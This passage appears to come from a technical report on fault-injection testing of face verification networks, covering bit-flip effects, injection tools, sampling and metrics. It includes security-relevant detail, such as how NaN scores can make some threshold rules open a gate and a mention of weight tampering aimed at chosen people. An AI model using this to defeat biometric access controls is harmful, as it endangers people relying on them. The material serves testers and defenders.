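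Networks at the other extreme store each weight and activation as one bit, standing for +1 or −1. These numbers have no exponent, so a flip can't create a huge value, but every flip reverses the number's sign. Khoshavi, Broyles and Bi (2020), in *A Survey on Impact of Transient Faults on BNN Inference Accelerators*, injected faults into such a network on an FPGA while it classified 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Flipping a hundred activation bits lowered accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on average. Flipping a hundred weight bits raised it by 0.24 points, or about two pictures, too small a change to count as an improvement.

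Individual runs can be much worse than the averages. *Entropy-Based Modeling for Estimating Soft Errors Impact on Binarized Neural Network Inference* (Khoshavi, Sargolzaei and colleagues, 2020) reports that the worst run of the same one-bit network lost 19.25% of its accuracy after 100 bursts, each flipping eight bits.

All of these results concern accidental flips. An electromagnetic pulse can corrupt many values at once and may rank the formats differently.

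### What the layers absorb and spread

A layer multiplies each input $x$ by a weight $w$ and adds up the products. If a fault changes the weight by $\delta$, the sum changes by $\delta x$, so the fault has no effect if $x$ is zero, as long as the faulty weight is finite. In a convolutional layer, the network slides the same small set of weights across the whole image, so one wrong weight can disturb an entire output map. In a fully connected layer, one wrong weight disturbs a single output, but the next fully connected layer spreads the error to all its outputs because each of them depends on every input.

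Two common operations, ReLU and max pooling, remove many errors before they reach the last layer. ReLU, the usual activation function, replaces negative values with zero. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block of the map. In AlexNet with 16-bit floating point, Li, Hari and colleagues found that ReLU or pooling stopped 84.36% of faults before the last layer. Only about 5.5% of the errors that got through changed the winning class.

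Some types of normalisation can also shrink an error. AlexNet and CaffeNet use local response normalisation after each of their first two layers, which scales a value down when it or its neighbours are large. Li, Hari and colleagues injected faults into the first layer and measured how far the activations moved from their correct values. The distance fell sharply after normalisation in AlexNet and CaffeNet, but stayed roughly level in NiN and ConvNet, which lack this step.

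Many later networks use batch normalisation instead. After training, it multiplies and shifts each map by fixed constants, so it scales an outlier by the same factor as any other value in the map. A face network with batch normalisation may therefore not have the protection measured in AlexNet.

Depth can help or hurt. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) models how errors in successive layers fade, add up roughly linearly or grow. A simple version is to suppose that each layer multiplies an incoming error by a factor $g$. After $L$ layers, an error of size $e$ has become

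$$e\,g^L.$$

Over 20 layers, $g = 0.9$ reduces the error to 12% of its original size, while $g = 1.1$ makes it almost seven times larger. In practice $g$ differs from layer to layer and depends on the size of the error, because ReLU and clipping affect small and large errors differently.

An error near the end of the network has few layers left to absorb it. In experiments by Li, Hari and colleagues, the fully connected layers at the end of AlexNet, CaffeNet and ConvNet were more likely than earlier layers to turn a fault into a wrong class. Normal values are also smaller in the late layers. AlexNet's first layer produced values from about −692 to 663, but its last layer only from −5.5 to 15.8, so an error of 100 could have little effect in the first layer but dominate the output of the last. In the larger FaceNet, two late layers hold about 98% of the weights, so most random weight faults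 would occur where few layers remain to correct them.

### Why large positive errors do the most harm

ReLU and max pooling suppress large negative errors but pass on large positive ones. If a fault makes an activation strongly negative, ReLU sets it to zero, so the network loses at most the original value. ReLU passes on a strongly positive activation, and max pooling then selects it over the correct values around it.

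An 8-bit accelerator limits the damage but does not remove this imbalance. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network Accelerator Pipeline*, simulated a typical design, which multiplies 8-bit inputs by 8-bit weights and adds the products in a 32-bit register called an accumulator. It then divides the sum by a power of two, rounds it, clips it to the range from −128 to 127 and applies ReLU.

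Suppose the accumulator holds 1,280 and the circuit divides by 256, so the correct output is 5. Counting bits from zero, single flips would have these effects:

| Flipped bit | Accumulator | After division, rounding and clipping | After ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,280 | 5 | 5 |
| Bit 3 | 1,288 | 5 | 5 |
| Bit 12 | 5,376 | 21 | 21 |
| Bit 20 | 1,049,856 | 127 | 127 |
| Sign bit | −2,147,482,368 | −128 | 0 |

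Rounding removes the error from the flip in bit 3. The sign flip causes by far the largest error in the accumulator, yet the output falls only from 5 to 0. The flip in bit 20 causes a smaller error but raises the output to 127.

Li, Ge and colleagues, in *Soft Error Mitigation for Deep Convolution Neural Network on FPGA Accelerators*, measured this imbalance on CIFAR-10 with 8-bit versions of ResNet-20, MobileNetV2 and GoogLeNet. They added 128 to a random 0.015% of each convolutional layer's output values. ResNet-20's accuracy fell from 93.8% to below 90%, and accuracy for the other two fell from about 92% to about 70%. When they set random values to zero instead, ResNet-20's accuracy stayed above 90% until they had zeroed 3% of the values, 200 times the share used in the first test. Several errors at once in the lower four bits had almost no effect.

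Li, Hari and colleagues saw a similar pattern in AlexNet with 16-bit floating point. They found that 80% of the faulty values that led to a wrong class lay outside the layer's normal range, compared with 9.67% of those that did no harm.

The imbalance also appears in spiking networks, whose neurons send pulses instead of numbers. Putra, Hanif and Shafique (2023) found in *RescueSNN* that weight bits stuck at 1 reduced accuracy more than bits stuck at 0. They argue that when a damaged neuron stops firing, others that recognise the same class can replace it, whereas an overactive neuron pushes the result towards its class whatever the picture shows. In a network that computes face embeddings instead of classes, a value that is large for every face causes a comparable problem by making all the embeddings similar.

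### Why a bad arithmetic unit can be worse than bad memory

A wrong bit in memory usually corrupts one weight or one activation, but an arithmetic unit handles a share of the whole network's calculations, so a lasting defect in it can disturb every layer. In one array that Li, Ge and colleagues simulated, 128 units worked in parallel. One defective unit would affect about one in 128 outputs, and the errors would recur with every image.

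A comparison of memory faults and arithmetic unit faults in ResNet-20 added the largest possible error in each case. One wrong weight or input value in memory had little effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy, while one faulty arithmetic unit greatly reduced it. This is a worst case, since a real unit may fail only for certain inputs, but the result supports testing separately for defective arithmetic.

*High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2020) studied defects such as stuck bits in the units that multiply and add. A stuck bit in a higher position was generally more likely to cause a wrong output, though rounding to fewer bits hid some of the faults.

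Even a brief disturbance can cause serious errors if it hits certain registers. Jonckers and colleagues flipped bits at random moments in different registers of their simulated accelerator and checked whether the predicted class changed. MNIST, in the table, is a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Network and data | Normal accuracy | Accumulator faults that changed the class, at worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
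| Three fully connected layers, MNIST | 96.9% | About 25% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.6% | About 2.5% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 70.8% | About 30% |

Faults in the 8-bit registers rarely changed the predicted class. The accumulator is more vulnerable because its 32 bits allow much larger errors and because it holds a running sum for many steps, which gives a particle more time to hit it.

Jonckers and colleagues attribute the high figure on CIFAR-10 to the network's low accuracy, which leaves many pictures close to a wrong class before the fault. Three combinations of network and data are too few to isolate that cause, but the explanation is plausible and would apply equally to face comparisons that score close to the threshold. Testing on easy, well-lit portraits would therefore underestimate the harm at a badly lit gate.

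An error can also spread when several units share a value. *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, reports a simulation of 10 million trials on random inputs. A flipped bit in a register that passes activations along a row could corrupt several columns of results, and such an error became more likely to affect the output as the array grew.

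### From a wrong embedding to a wrong decision

None of the experiments above used faces, and nearly all of them counted a fault as harmful only if it changed the predicted class or reduced accuracy. In a face verifier, the error reaches the embedding, and the result depends on what the system compares that embedding with.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. The last layer of a network usually adds a constant, called a bias, to each output. If a fault corrupts a bias, it shifts every embedding by the same amount in the same direction before the system scales the embedding to length 1. Let $u$ be that direction, and let $a$ and $b$ be the correct embeddings of two strangers. Suppose $u$, $a$ and $b$ all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so the strangers' correct score is 0. The threshold is 0.4, and the fault adds $3u$ to every embedding.

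If both photographs pass through the damaged network, the strangers now score

$$\frac{(a+3u)\cdot(b+3u)}{\|a+3u\|\,\|b+3u\|}=\frac{0+9}{\sqrt{10}\times\sqrt{10}}=0.9.$$

The shared error $3u$ is three times as long as the part that distinguishes one face from another, so the damaged embeddings all point in nearly the same direction, and the system accepts different people as the same person.

If the template predates the fault, only the probe carries the error. Even a person whose new photograph would normally give exactly the same embedding as the template now scores

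$$\frac{a\cdot(a+3u)}{\|a\|\,\|a+3u\|}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 0.32.$$

No comparison can score better than a perfect match, so the system rejects everyone. The same damaged network has a false match rate of 100% in one test and a false non-match rate of 100% in the other.

Smaller shifts show which failure appears first:

| Size of the shift | Two strangers, both embeddings damaged | Perfect match with an old template |
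| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

These strangers score above the threshold once the shift reaches about 0.82. The perfect match is still accepted until about 2.29, but a more typical user, who normally scores 0.7, would be rejected from about 1.44. A shift of 1 would therefore let strangers match one another, while most people with old templates would notice nothing.

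This fault could leave closed-set accuracy unchanged. If $u$ is at right angles to all the correct embeddings, a pair that normally scores $s$ scores $(s+9)/10$ when both embeddings are damaged and $s/\sqrt{10}$ when only the probe is. Both formulas keep the scores in their original order, so a search that returns the best candidate without a threshold would still return the same person.

Most real faults shift different embeddings by different amounts, and the shift will rarely be at right angles to every face's embedding. A tester should still run the comparison with templates made before the fault and again with templates made after it, because either test alone can miss a complete failure.

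A much larger error can have the opposite effect. If the fault adds $10^{10}$ to one number in every embedding, scaling makes that number almost exactly 1 and the rest almost 0, so any two damaged embeddings score about 1 and everyone matches. If the fault adds $1.7 \times 10^{37}$ instead, the system squares that number when it calculates the embedding's length. The square exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, so the hardware records the length as infinity. Dividing by infinity turns the whole embedding into zeros, which score 0 against everyone, so no one matches. Software that calculates the length with higher precision would avoid the overflow, and everyone would match again.

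### When the score is not a number

Floating-point formats reserve some bit patterns for "not a number" (NaN), the result of undefined operations such as infinity divided by infinity or zero divided by zero. A single bit flip can also produce a NaN directly. A 32-bit weight of 1.5 has a stored exponent of 127, and flipping the top exponent bit changes it to 255, which the format reserves for infinity and NaN. The weight becomes NaN because its fraction field isn't zero. A weight of exactly 1 has a zero fraction field, so it would become infinity.

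Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN. A NaN weight in a convolutional layer can therefore fill an output map with NaNs, and the next layer can spread them to all of its own maps. Some versions of ReLU turn NaN into zero and others pass it on, so the same fault may disappear in one software library and reach the embedding in another. 8-bit integers cannot represent NaN, but a network that uses them can still produce a NaN embedding. If a fault sets all the network's outputs to zero, scaling the embedding to length 1 divides zero by zero unless the software guards against it.

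The system then compares a NaN score with the threshold. Under the floating-point rules, testing whether NaN is greater than, less than or equal to any number returns false, so the decision depends on how the programmer wrote the rule.

| Rule | Result when the score or distance is NaN |
| --- | --- |
| If the score is at least 0.4, open the door; otherwise keep it shut | Stays shut |
| If the score is below 0.4, keep the door shut; otherwise open it | Opens |
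| If the distance is at most 1.1, open the door; otherwise keep it shut | Stays shut |
| If the distance is above 1.1, keep the door shut; otherwise open it | Opens |

For ordinary numbers, the two score rules always agree, and so do the two distance rules, so tests with fault-free hardware and valid images can't reveal which version a product uses. With the unsafe version, a fault that makes every embedding NaN causes the product to accept anyone whose face the camera detects. A safe program checks that the score is an ordinary number before comparing it with the threshold, and refuses a match if it isn't.

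One-to-many search can fail in a similar way. A simple program starts with the first person in the gallery as the best candidate and replaces them whenever it finds a higher score. If the probe contains NaN, all the scores are NaN and none is higher than another, so the program returns the first person every time.

NaN scores can also corrupt the test results. A NaN score is not above, equal to, or below the threshold, so it counts as neither a false match nor a false non-match. A network that returned only NaN scores would therefore appear to have an FMR and an FNMR of zero. The tester has to count NaN scores separately and record whether the door opened.

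## Injecting the faults

A fault injection campaign repeats one short experiment thousands of times, with a different fault each time. The share of runs that end in a wrong decision estimates how vulnerable the face classifier is to the kind of fault injected.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the network, its number format, the software versions, the threshold and the list of image pairs.
2. Run all the pairs without a fault and save the embeddings, scores, decisions and running time.
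3. Choose where the fault strikes, when it strikes and how long it lasts.
4. Inject the fault and check that it took effect.
5. Run the same pairs again.
6. Compare the results with the saved ones and record the outcome.
7. Restore the fault-free system and return to step 3.

Engineers call step 2 the golden run. It's worth doing twice, to see whether rounding differences alone change any scores.

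The fault model determines the choices in step 3. To imitate a particle strike on a stored weight, the tester flips one bit before the first pair and leaves it flipped for every pair. To imitate a disturbed multiplication, the tester corrupts one value while the network processes one image. To imitate a defective multiplier, the tester repeats the fault every time the network uses that multiplier. If the product stores templates, the campaign should include templates created before the fault and after it.

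Step 4 matters because an injection can miss. For example, a fault aimed at an instruction that never runs changes nothing, and without a check it would count as evidence of robustness. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into language models, and their software confirmed that each run had the planned number of flips.

Some tests delay step 7 on purpose. In *SPINE*, Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026) used a debugger to flip weight bits in the memory of a small Arm Cortex-M3 processor that classified satellite images. They added one flip at a time to a layer until the answer for at least one image differed from the golden run. Then they reloaded the weights and started again, aiming for 100 wrong answers per layer. This imitates a device that collects faults for months between reloads. Networks with 4-bit weights failed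 after fewer flips when two weights shared a byte than when each had its own, because half of the bits are padding when each weight has its own byte.

### Sorting the outcomes

Most studies sort the outcomes into masked faults (which leave the output unchanged), silent data corruption, and crashes or hangs. They define corruption differently, so percentages from different studies may not be comparable. Chai and colleagues count any difference in a language model's output. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2024) classifies silent corruption in image classifiers as safe if only the confidence score changes and critical if the predicted class changes.

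The same split works for one-to-one face verification:

| Outcome | What the tester sees |
| --- | --- |
| Masked | Every score equals its fault-free value |
| Safe silent corruption | Some scores change, but no decision does |
| Critical silent corruption | At least one decision changes, with no alarm |
| Crash or hang | The program stops, reports an error or exceeds a time limit |

The time limit is necessary because a hung program never finishes by itself. The tester should count NaN scores separately. They should also save every score, because the outcome class doesn't show whether a fault caused one wrong decision or ten thousand.

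### Levels of injection

Many hardware faults start in a circuit and end as a wrong value in the network. The tester can inject the fault at either end or at any point between the two.

Software injection changes the network's numbers directly, usually in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. It adds little time. In *MRFI*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured 87.9 seconds for a GPU test with a fault and 86.8 seconds without one. Software injection imitates a wrong bit in memory well, since the network would read the same wrong weight either way, but it is less suited to imitating a defective circuit because PyTorch doesn't record which multiplier handled which numbers.

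Instruction-level injection interferes with a program while it runs on a real processor. Chai and colleagues extended NVBitFI, a tool that does this on Nvidia GPUs. A first run records the instructions that the GPU executes. The software then picks a random instruction, one of its registers and one bit in that register, and flips the bit when the instruction executes in a second run. This method works on current GPUs even though their internal designs are secret. It can also crash the program, for example when the corrupted register holds a memory address.

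Circuit simulation reproduces the chip's registers clock cycle by clock cycle and is very slow. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) studies a network that selects events at a particle physics detector. Injecting one fault per simulation into each of its 211,245 signals would have taken about 488 days, even with simulations in parallel. The researchers instead injected a fault every 1,846 nanoseconds, or about 135 in a typical simulation. With so many faults, it's hard to tell which one was responsible when a simulation fails.

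In FPGA emulation, the tester builds the accelerator on a reconfigurable chip and injects faults into it there. In *Late Breaking Result*, Masar, Mrazek and Sekanina (2025) added fault injection logic to an accelerator running ResNet-18 and found this an order of magnitude faster than emulating the faults in software. The tester can also flip the FPGA's configuration bits, which is a direct test if the product uses an FPGA but only an approximation for other kinds of chip.

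A particle beam produces real faults, but the tester can't choose which bits it hits. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a test of a spiking network on an FPGA at ChipIR, a neutron facility in England. The beam covered a 10 by 10 centimetre square, so the researchers positioned the board to keep most other critical components out of it. They also built the control circuits in triplicate, because a strike there could have cut off communication with the network.

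| Level | Speed | Realism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Close to a normal run | Good for wrong bits in memory, poor for defective circuits |
| Machine instructions | Slower than software, much faster than simulating the chip | Includes crashes and wrong arithmetic, but not every internal circuit |
| Circuit simulation | Often far too slow for a whole network | Includes control signals, but requires the chip's design files |
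| FPGA emulation | Seconds per fault | Direct for FPGA products, approximate for other chips |
| Particle beam | Real time, during limited hours at a facility | Real particle strikes on the real device, but no defects from manufacture |

### Two current tools

MRFI, the free PyTorch tool by Huang and colleagues, keeps the fault settings in a text file, so the tester doesn't have to edit the network. A "selector" picks the fault positions, which are fixed to imitate a permanent fault or random to imitate transient ones. An "error model" then flips bits, forces them to a value or adds noise. An optional "quantizer" converts the values to integers before the injection and back afterwards. "Observers" compare each layer with the golden run to measure how far the error has spread.

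MRFI can also draw a random number of flips for each run, which matters at low bit error rates. In a network with 800 million bits and an error rate of one in a billion, the average number of flips is 0.8. Rounding would put exactly one flip in every run, but about 45% of such networks would have none.

ENFOR-SA (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) is a newer free tool that adds circuit simulation with little slowdown. It is designed for systolic arrays, which are grids of multiply-and-add units that pass data to their neighbours. PyTorch runs the network as usual until it reaches the target layer. The tool then sends one small block of that layer's multiplication to a simulated array, flips a bit in one register at one clock cycle, and returns the result to PyTorch, which finishes the run.

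For ResNet-50's first layer, simulating the whole chip, with an 8-by-8 array, took 1 hour 16 minutes, while simulating only the array took about 6 seconds. Across ten ImageNet classifiers and nearly 42 million faults, tests with ENFOR-SA took on average 6% longer than software injection.

The circuit simulation also includes faults that have no counterpart in PyTorch. Each unit in the array has a control bit that marks incoming data as valid. If a fault clears this bit, the unit skips one addition. Another control bit makes a unit pass on its running sum. A fault that sets this bit at the wrong moment corrupts that unit and every unit below it in the column.

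Tonetto and colleagues found that 0.55% of faults in the simulated array changed the predicted class, compared with 2.98% of faults injected in software. The gap was small for GoogLeNet (0.61% and 0.97%) but large for DeiT-T, a small vision transformer (0.91% and 9.95%). A tester therefore can't correct software results by dividing them by a fixed number.

Huang and colleagues reported better agreement between MRFI and a systolic array simulator on VGG-16. Accuracy fell similarly with both tools as the number of flips grew. However, they compared overall trends, while Tonetto and colleagues compared failure rates and included the registers inside the multiply-and-add units. Neither result suggests that software injection exaggerates the harm from a wrong weight in memory.

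Both tools accept PyTorch models, so a tester could load a face recognition network. The published experiments all use image classifiers, and the tester would have to write the code that compares embeddings and applies the threshold.

### When the level changes the answer

Esposito and colleagues tested whether the injection level affects which protection looks best. They used three image classifiers, LeNet-5 on handwritten digits and MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They tested each classifier without protection and with each of three protections, Ranger, Swap ReLU6 and Adaptive Clipper, which all limit how large activations can become.

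In software, the researchers flipped bits in weights and activations. At the instruction level, they made bits stick at 0 or 1 in a GPU's registers (10,496 runs) and in the inputs and outputs of its arithmetic units (1,536 runs). They counted how often each stuck bit changed a value and used similar error rates in the software tests. The instruction-level tests took about 96 hours on one workstation, while the software tests took about three hours on a much larger cluster.

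The table shows MobileNetV2's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the highest error rate they compared, about one wrong bit in 100,000.

| Version | Flipped bits in weights | Stuck bits in arithmetic units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unprotected | 66.56% | 34.32% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 72.45% | 49.11% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 81.63% | 60.63% |
| Ranger | 69.37% | 68.47% |

Swap ReLU6 did best in the software test, and Ranger did best against faulty arithmetic. A company that chose Swap ReLU6 because of the software results would get accuracy eight points lower than with Ranger if its real problem was a defective arithmetic unit.

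The exact ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because the paper gives two fault-free accuracies for MobileNetV2 with Swap ReLU6, 82.46% in the software test and 72.80% in the instruction-level test. Measured by points lost from fault-free accuracy, Swap ReLU6 and Ranger are almost level against faulty arithmetic, at 12.2 and 12.8. The order still changes between the software and instruction levels. Adaptive Clipper lost fewer points than Ranger in software (4.0 against 11.9) but far more against faulty arithmetic (35.0 against 12.8). Part of this change may come from the type of fault, since the researchers used bit flips in software and stuck bits at the instruction level.

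The difference in crashes is clearer. None of the software injections crashed or hung MobileNetV2, but up to 47.5% of register faults did, mainly because they led to illegal memory accesses.

*On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems* (Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues, 2025) compares software injection with faults on a real board, the Kria KV260. Its FPGA ran AMD's ready-made neural accelerator with 14 ImageNet classifiers, from MobileNet to VGG19. On the board, the researchers flipped one configuration bit at a time, which altered the accelerator's circuit. They tested every network with the same 5,000 faults and the same 500 photographs. In software, they either flipped a bit in a weight or forced one bit position in a layer's activations to 1.

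| Effect on the 500 photographs | Board | Weight faults in software | Activation faults in software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.07% | 0.13% | 22.76% |
| Only confidence scores changed | 0.28% | 50.14% | 58.02% |
| 1 to 50 predictions changed | 5.92% | 24.51% | 12.68% |
| More than 50 predictions changed | 6.61% | 25.22% | 6.54% |
| Crash or hang | 1.12% | 0% | 0% |

About half of the weight faults injected in software changed at least one prediction, compared with only one in eight board faults, because many configuration bits have no effect on the circuit. But of the board faults that had any visible effect, 90% changed predictions and another 8% stopped the device. Buccellato and colleagues conclude that software injection underestimates the impact of faults, but their results support this only for faults that have a visible effect. The board also used 8-bit integers while the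 software test used 32-bit floating point, so the format may explain some of the difference.

The board test revealed the crashes and hangs, which the software test missed. It also showed all 14 networks degrading in much the same way, whereas in software the damage varied greatly between them. An engineer who chose the most robust network from the software results might gain nothing on this board.

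Injecting faults on the board was more realistic but slower. Each injection took about 10.5 seconds, including 9.4 seconds to reconfigure the FPGA, compared with 2.8 seconds in software. At that rate, 70,000 injections would take eight and a half days on one board, so the researchers used three at once.

### How many faults to inject

A face network with 25 million 32-bit weights has 800 million bits that could flip. Testing every bit would take 71 years at 2.8 seconds per bit, so the tester has to inject faults into a random sample of bits.

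Suppose a share $p$ of the $N$ possible faults would cause a failure, and the tester injects $n$ of them. The share of failures in the sample varies from one sample to another, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If the tester never injects the same fault twice, the deviation is slightly smaller, by a factor of $\sqrt{(N-n)/(N-1)}$. The error margin $e$ is the deviation multiplied by a constant $t$, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence and about 2.58 for 99%:

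$$e = t\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}.$$

Squaring both sides and multiplying by $n(N-1)$ gives

$$e^2\,n(N-1) = t^2p(1-p)(N-n).$$

Solving for $n$ gives the usual formula, which fault researchers take from *Statistical Fault Injection* (2009):

$$n = \frac{N}{1+e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}.$$

The tester doesn't know $p$ in advance, but $p = 0.5$ gives the largest sample and is therefore the safe choice. For 800 million bits, 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point,

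$$n = \frac{800{,}000{,}000}{1+0.01^2\times\dfrac{799{,}999{,}999}{1.96^2\times 0.25}} \approx 9{,}600.$$

These injections take about seven and a half hours at 2.8 seconds each. A network ten times as large would need almost the same number of injections.

A sample with no failures doesn't prove that the network is safe. If 9,600 random flips cause no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a network with 800 million bits could still have up to about 250,000 dangerous ones.

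The formula's margin also applies only to the network as a whole. Each of the 32 bit positions receives about 300 of the 9,600 flips, so the margin for one position, such as the top exponent bit, is 5.7 points instead of 1. The margin can be even wider for individual layers. In the larger FaceNet, two layers hold nearly all the weights, so the other layers together would receive only about 200 flips.

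Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues examined this problem in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*. They injected all 17.2 million possible stuck-bit faults into the weights of ResNet-20, a small CIFAR-10 classifier, which took about 37 days. They then compared the complete results with those from four sampling methods, each with a target margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence.

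| Sampling method | Injections | Average margin per layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sample for the whole network | 16,625 | 1.57 points |
| One sample for each layer | 307,650 | 0.19 points |
| One sample for each bit position in each layer | 4,885,760 | 0.06 points |
| The same, with fewer injections in harmless bits | 207,837 | 0.08 points |

The whole-network sample put only 27 faults in the first layer. The last method reduces the number of injections by estimating $p$ separately for each bit position, based on how far a flip moves the weights on average. If $p$ is 0.01 instead of 0.5, a one-point margin at 95% confidence takes about 380 injections instead of 9,600. If the estimate of $p$ is too low, the real margin will be wider than planned, so the tester should recalculate the margin from the observed failure rate.

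A tester limited to 9,600 injections can still distribute them better. Giving 1,000 each to the sign bit and the eight exponent bits reduces the margin of error for each of these nine important positions from 5.7 to 3.1 points and leaves about 26 injections for each fraction bit.

The results then need reweighting, because the sample no longer has the same mix of bits as the memory. If 10% of flips in the nine important positions cause failures and no others do, 9.4% of this sample will fail. The true rate for a random flip is $9/32 \times 10\%$, or 2.8%.

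If every layer is equally likely to be chosen for injection, small layers receive far more faults relative to their size than large ones. A PyTorchFI extension, described in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023), can instead choose layers in proportion to their size.

The effect of a flip also depends on the value the bit belongs to. ReLU sets many activations to exactly 0. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0 gives only 2, which may do no harm, while the same flip can make a small nonzero value enormous. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to reduce the sample further. Its free tool divides each layer's values into ranges within which values react similarly to a flip. It injects more faults into ranges that are common and whose outcome is hard to predict, then weights the results by how often each range occurs.

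TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes for activation faults in ResNet8, another small CIFAR-10 classifier. An earlier method that samples by layer and bit position needed 740,354 injections and over seven hours. TreeFI's estimates stayed within one point of a complete test's results. Bires and colleagues have tried it only on classifiers that use 32-bit floating point, so a tester using it on a face network should check its estimates against a larger plain sample.

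All these sample sizes are numbers of faults. The number of image pairs run with each fault is a separate choice, and running more pairs doesn't make up for too few faults. Buccellato and colleagues' 5,000 faults per network give a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points on the share of harmful faults, no matter how many photographs they use.

### Common mistakes

Using one random seed is risky, especially in tests that flip many bits at once. At a bit error rate of one in 100 million, a network with 800 million bits has about eight flipped bits. There is a 78% chance that none of them is a top exponent bit, so a single run will probably miss the most damaging kind of flip. Repeating the test with many seeds shows how much the result varies. Bires and colleagues used 15 seeds even for single flips.

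Testing only single flips leaves out low-voltage memory and defective multipliers, both of which can cause many errors at once.

Some testers retune the threshold after injecting the fault. Suppose a fault raises the score between two strangers from 0 to 0.5 and the product's threshold is 0.4. Moving the threshold to 0.6 removes the false match from the test results, but the deployed product would still use 0.4 and accept the stranger.

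Leaving out crashes can make a dangerous bit look safe. In Guimarães and colleagues' 8-bit networks, flips in the sign bit rarely caused silent errors because they tended to crash the program instead, so a report that listed only silent errors would rank the sign bit among the safest. The paper doesn't explain why a wrong weight would cause a crash. At a border gate, a crash may be better than a false match, but it still stops the queue.

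Failure percentages can mislead when two versions of a system use different amounts of memory. If 1,000 of 10,000 bits are dangerous, 10% of random flips cause a failure. Adding 10,000 unused bits lowers the figure to 5%, but the 1,000 dangerous bits remain and particles hit them just as often. The tester should multiply the failure rate by the number of bits before comparing versions. Even specialists often misinterpret results. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015) identified three widespread pitfalls in published evaluations of software-based fault protection, including papers from well-regarded conferences.

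## Measuring the loss and separating it from natural errors

After an injection campaign, the tester uses the scores from every fault to work out how much harm each one did. Fault studies usually reduce each run to one accuracy figure. *RAPID-DNN* (2026), a method for deploying networks on small edge devices, averages the loss of accuracy over all its fault trials. Esposito and colleagues divide the loss by the fault-free accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as a loss of 25%. Both calculations can make a dangerous fault in a face classifier look harmless.

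### Why average accuracy misleads

On a test set with 3,000 same-person pairs and 3,000 different-person pairs, a network with an FNMR of 0.5% and an FMR of one in a million should get about 99.75% of the pairs right. If every fault raised the FMR to one in a thousand, false matches would become a thousand times as common, but accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points, to 99.70%.

A very different set of faults can produce the same average loss. If 999 faults out of 1,000 do nothing and one makes the network accept everybody, accuracy under that one fault drops to 50%, and the average loss over all the faults is again about 0.05 points. The average therefore doesn't distinguish a system that becomes slightly less reliable after any fault from one that accepts everybody after one fault in a thousand.

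Average similarity scores have the same weakness, because only the scores near the threshold affect decisions. *Analysis of Adversarial Image Manipulations* (Lo, Pangelinan and King, 2023) tested a commercial face matcher on photographs of 500 celebrities after changing the brightness or colours. Brightening the probe lowered the average same-person score by 0.92%, but wrong rejections at a threshold of 0.8 rose by 71%. Darkening it lowered the average by 0.28% and raised wrong rejections by 15%. When the matcher searched a gallery for the best candidate, it found the right person 99.6% of the time, whether the photographs were original, brightened or darkened. A hardware fault that shifted the scores as these image changes did would be just as hard to see in an average.

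Another common summary is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal. That threshold can move with the scores, so the equal error rate does not change when a fault shifts all the scores together. In the earlier example, the corrupted bias kept all the scores in the same order, so the equal error rate would not change, even though the system accepted every stranger at its actual threshold. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for biometric tests, deprecates the equal error rate and similar single-number summaries.

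### What to report for each fault

A face test needs several measures, all taken at the threshold that the product uses.

| Measure | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| FMR and FNMR under the fault | Both error rates, calculated separately for each fault at the frozen threshold |
| Failure to capture | Share of images in which the damaged system finds no usable face |
| Changed decisions | Share of comparisons whose decision differs from the fault-free run |
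| Spread over faults | Median, 95th percentile and worst value of each measure above |
| Damage per enrolled person | Each person's wrong rejections and false matches, minus those in the fault-free run |

The failure-to-capture rate matters because the FMR and FNMR exclude attempts in which the detector finds no face. If a damaged detector misses 20% of faces and the later steps wrongly reject 1% of the rest, the system turns away 20.8% of legitimate users, but its FNMR is still 1%.

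ISO/IEC's advice on comparing test conditions works well for showing how a fault changes the scores. The tester draws one graph of FMR against threshold and another of FNMR against threshold, with a separate curve for each condition. In a fault test, one curve comes from the fault-free run and the others from the most damaging faults. A vertical line at the product's threshold shows how far each error rate has moved. A graph of FNMR against FMR is less suitable because it does not show the thresholds unless the tester marks them.

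The worst fault in a sample is probably not the worst one possible. In a test of 1,000 randomly chosen faults, as many as 0.3% of all possible faults could still be worse than the worst one tested.

Reporting the damage per person reveals faults that severely affect a few people. If a flipped bit makes one template in 10,000 useless, the overall FNMR rises by only about 0.01 percentage points, but the owner of that template is always rejected. An attacker may want this result. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) describes changes to a network's weights that cause errors only for chosen people.

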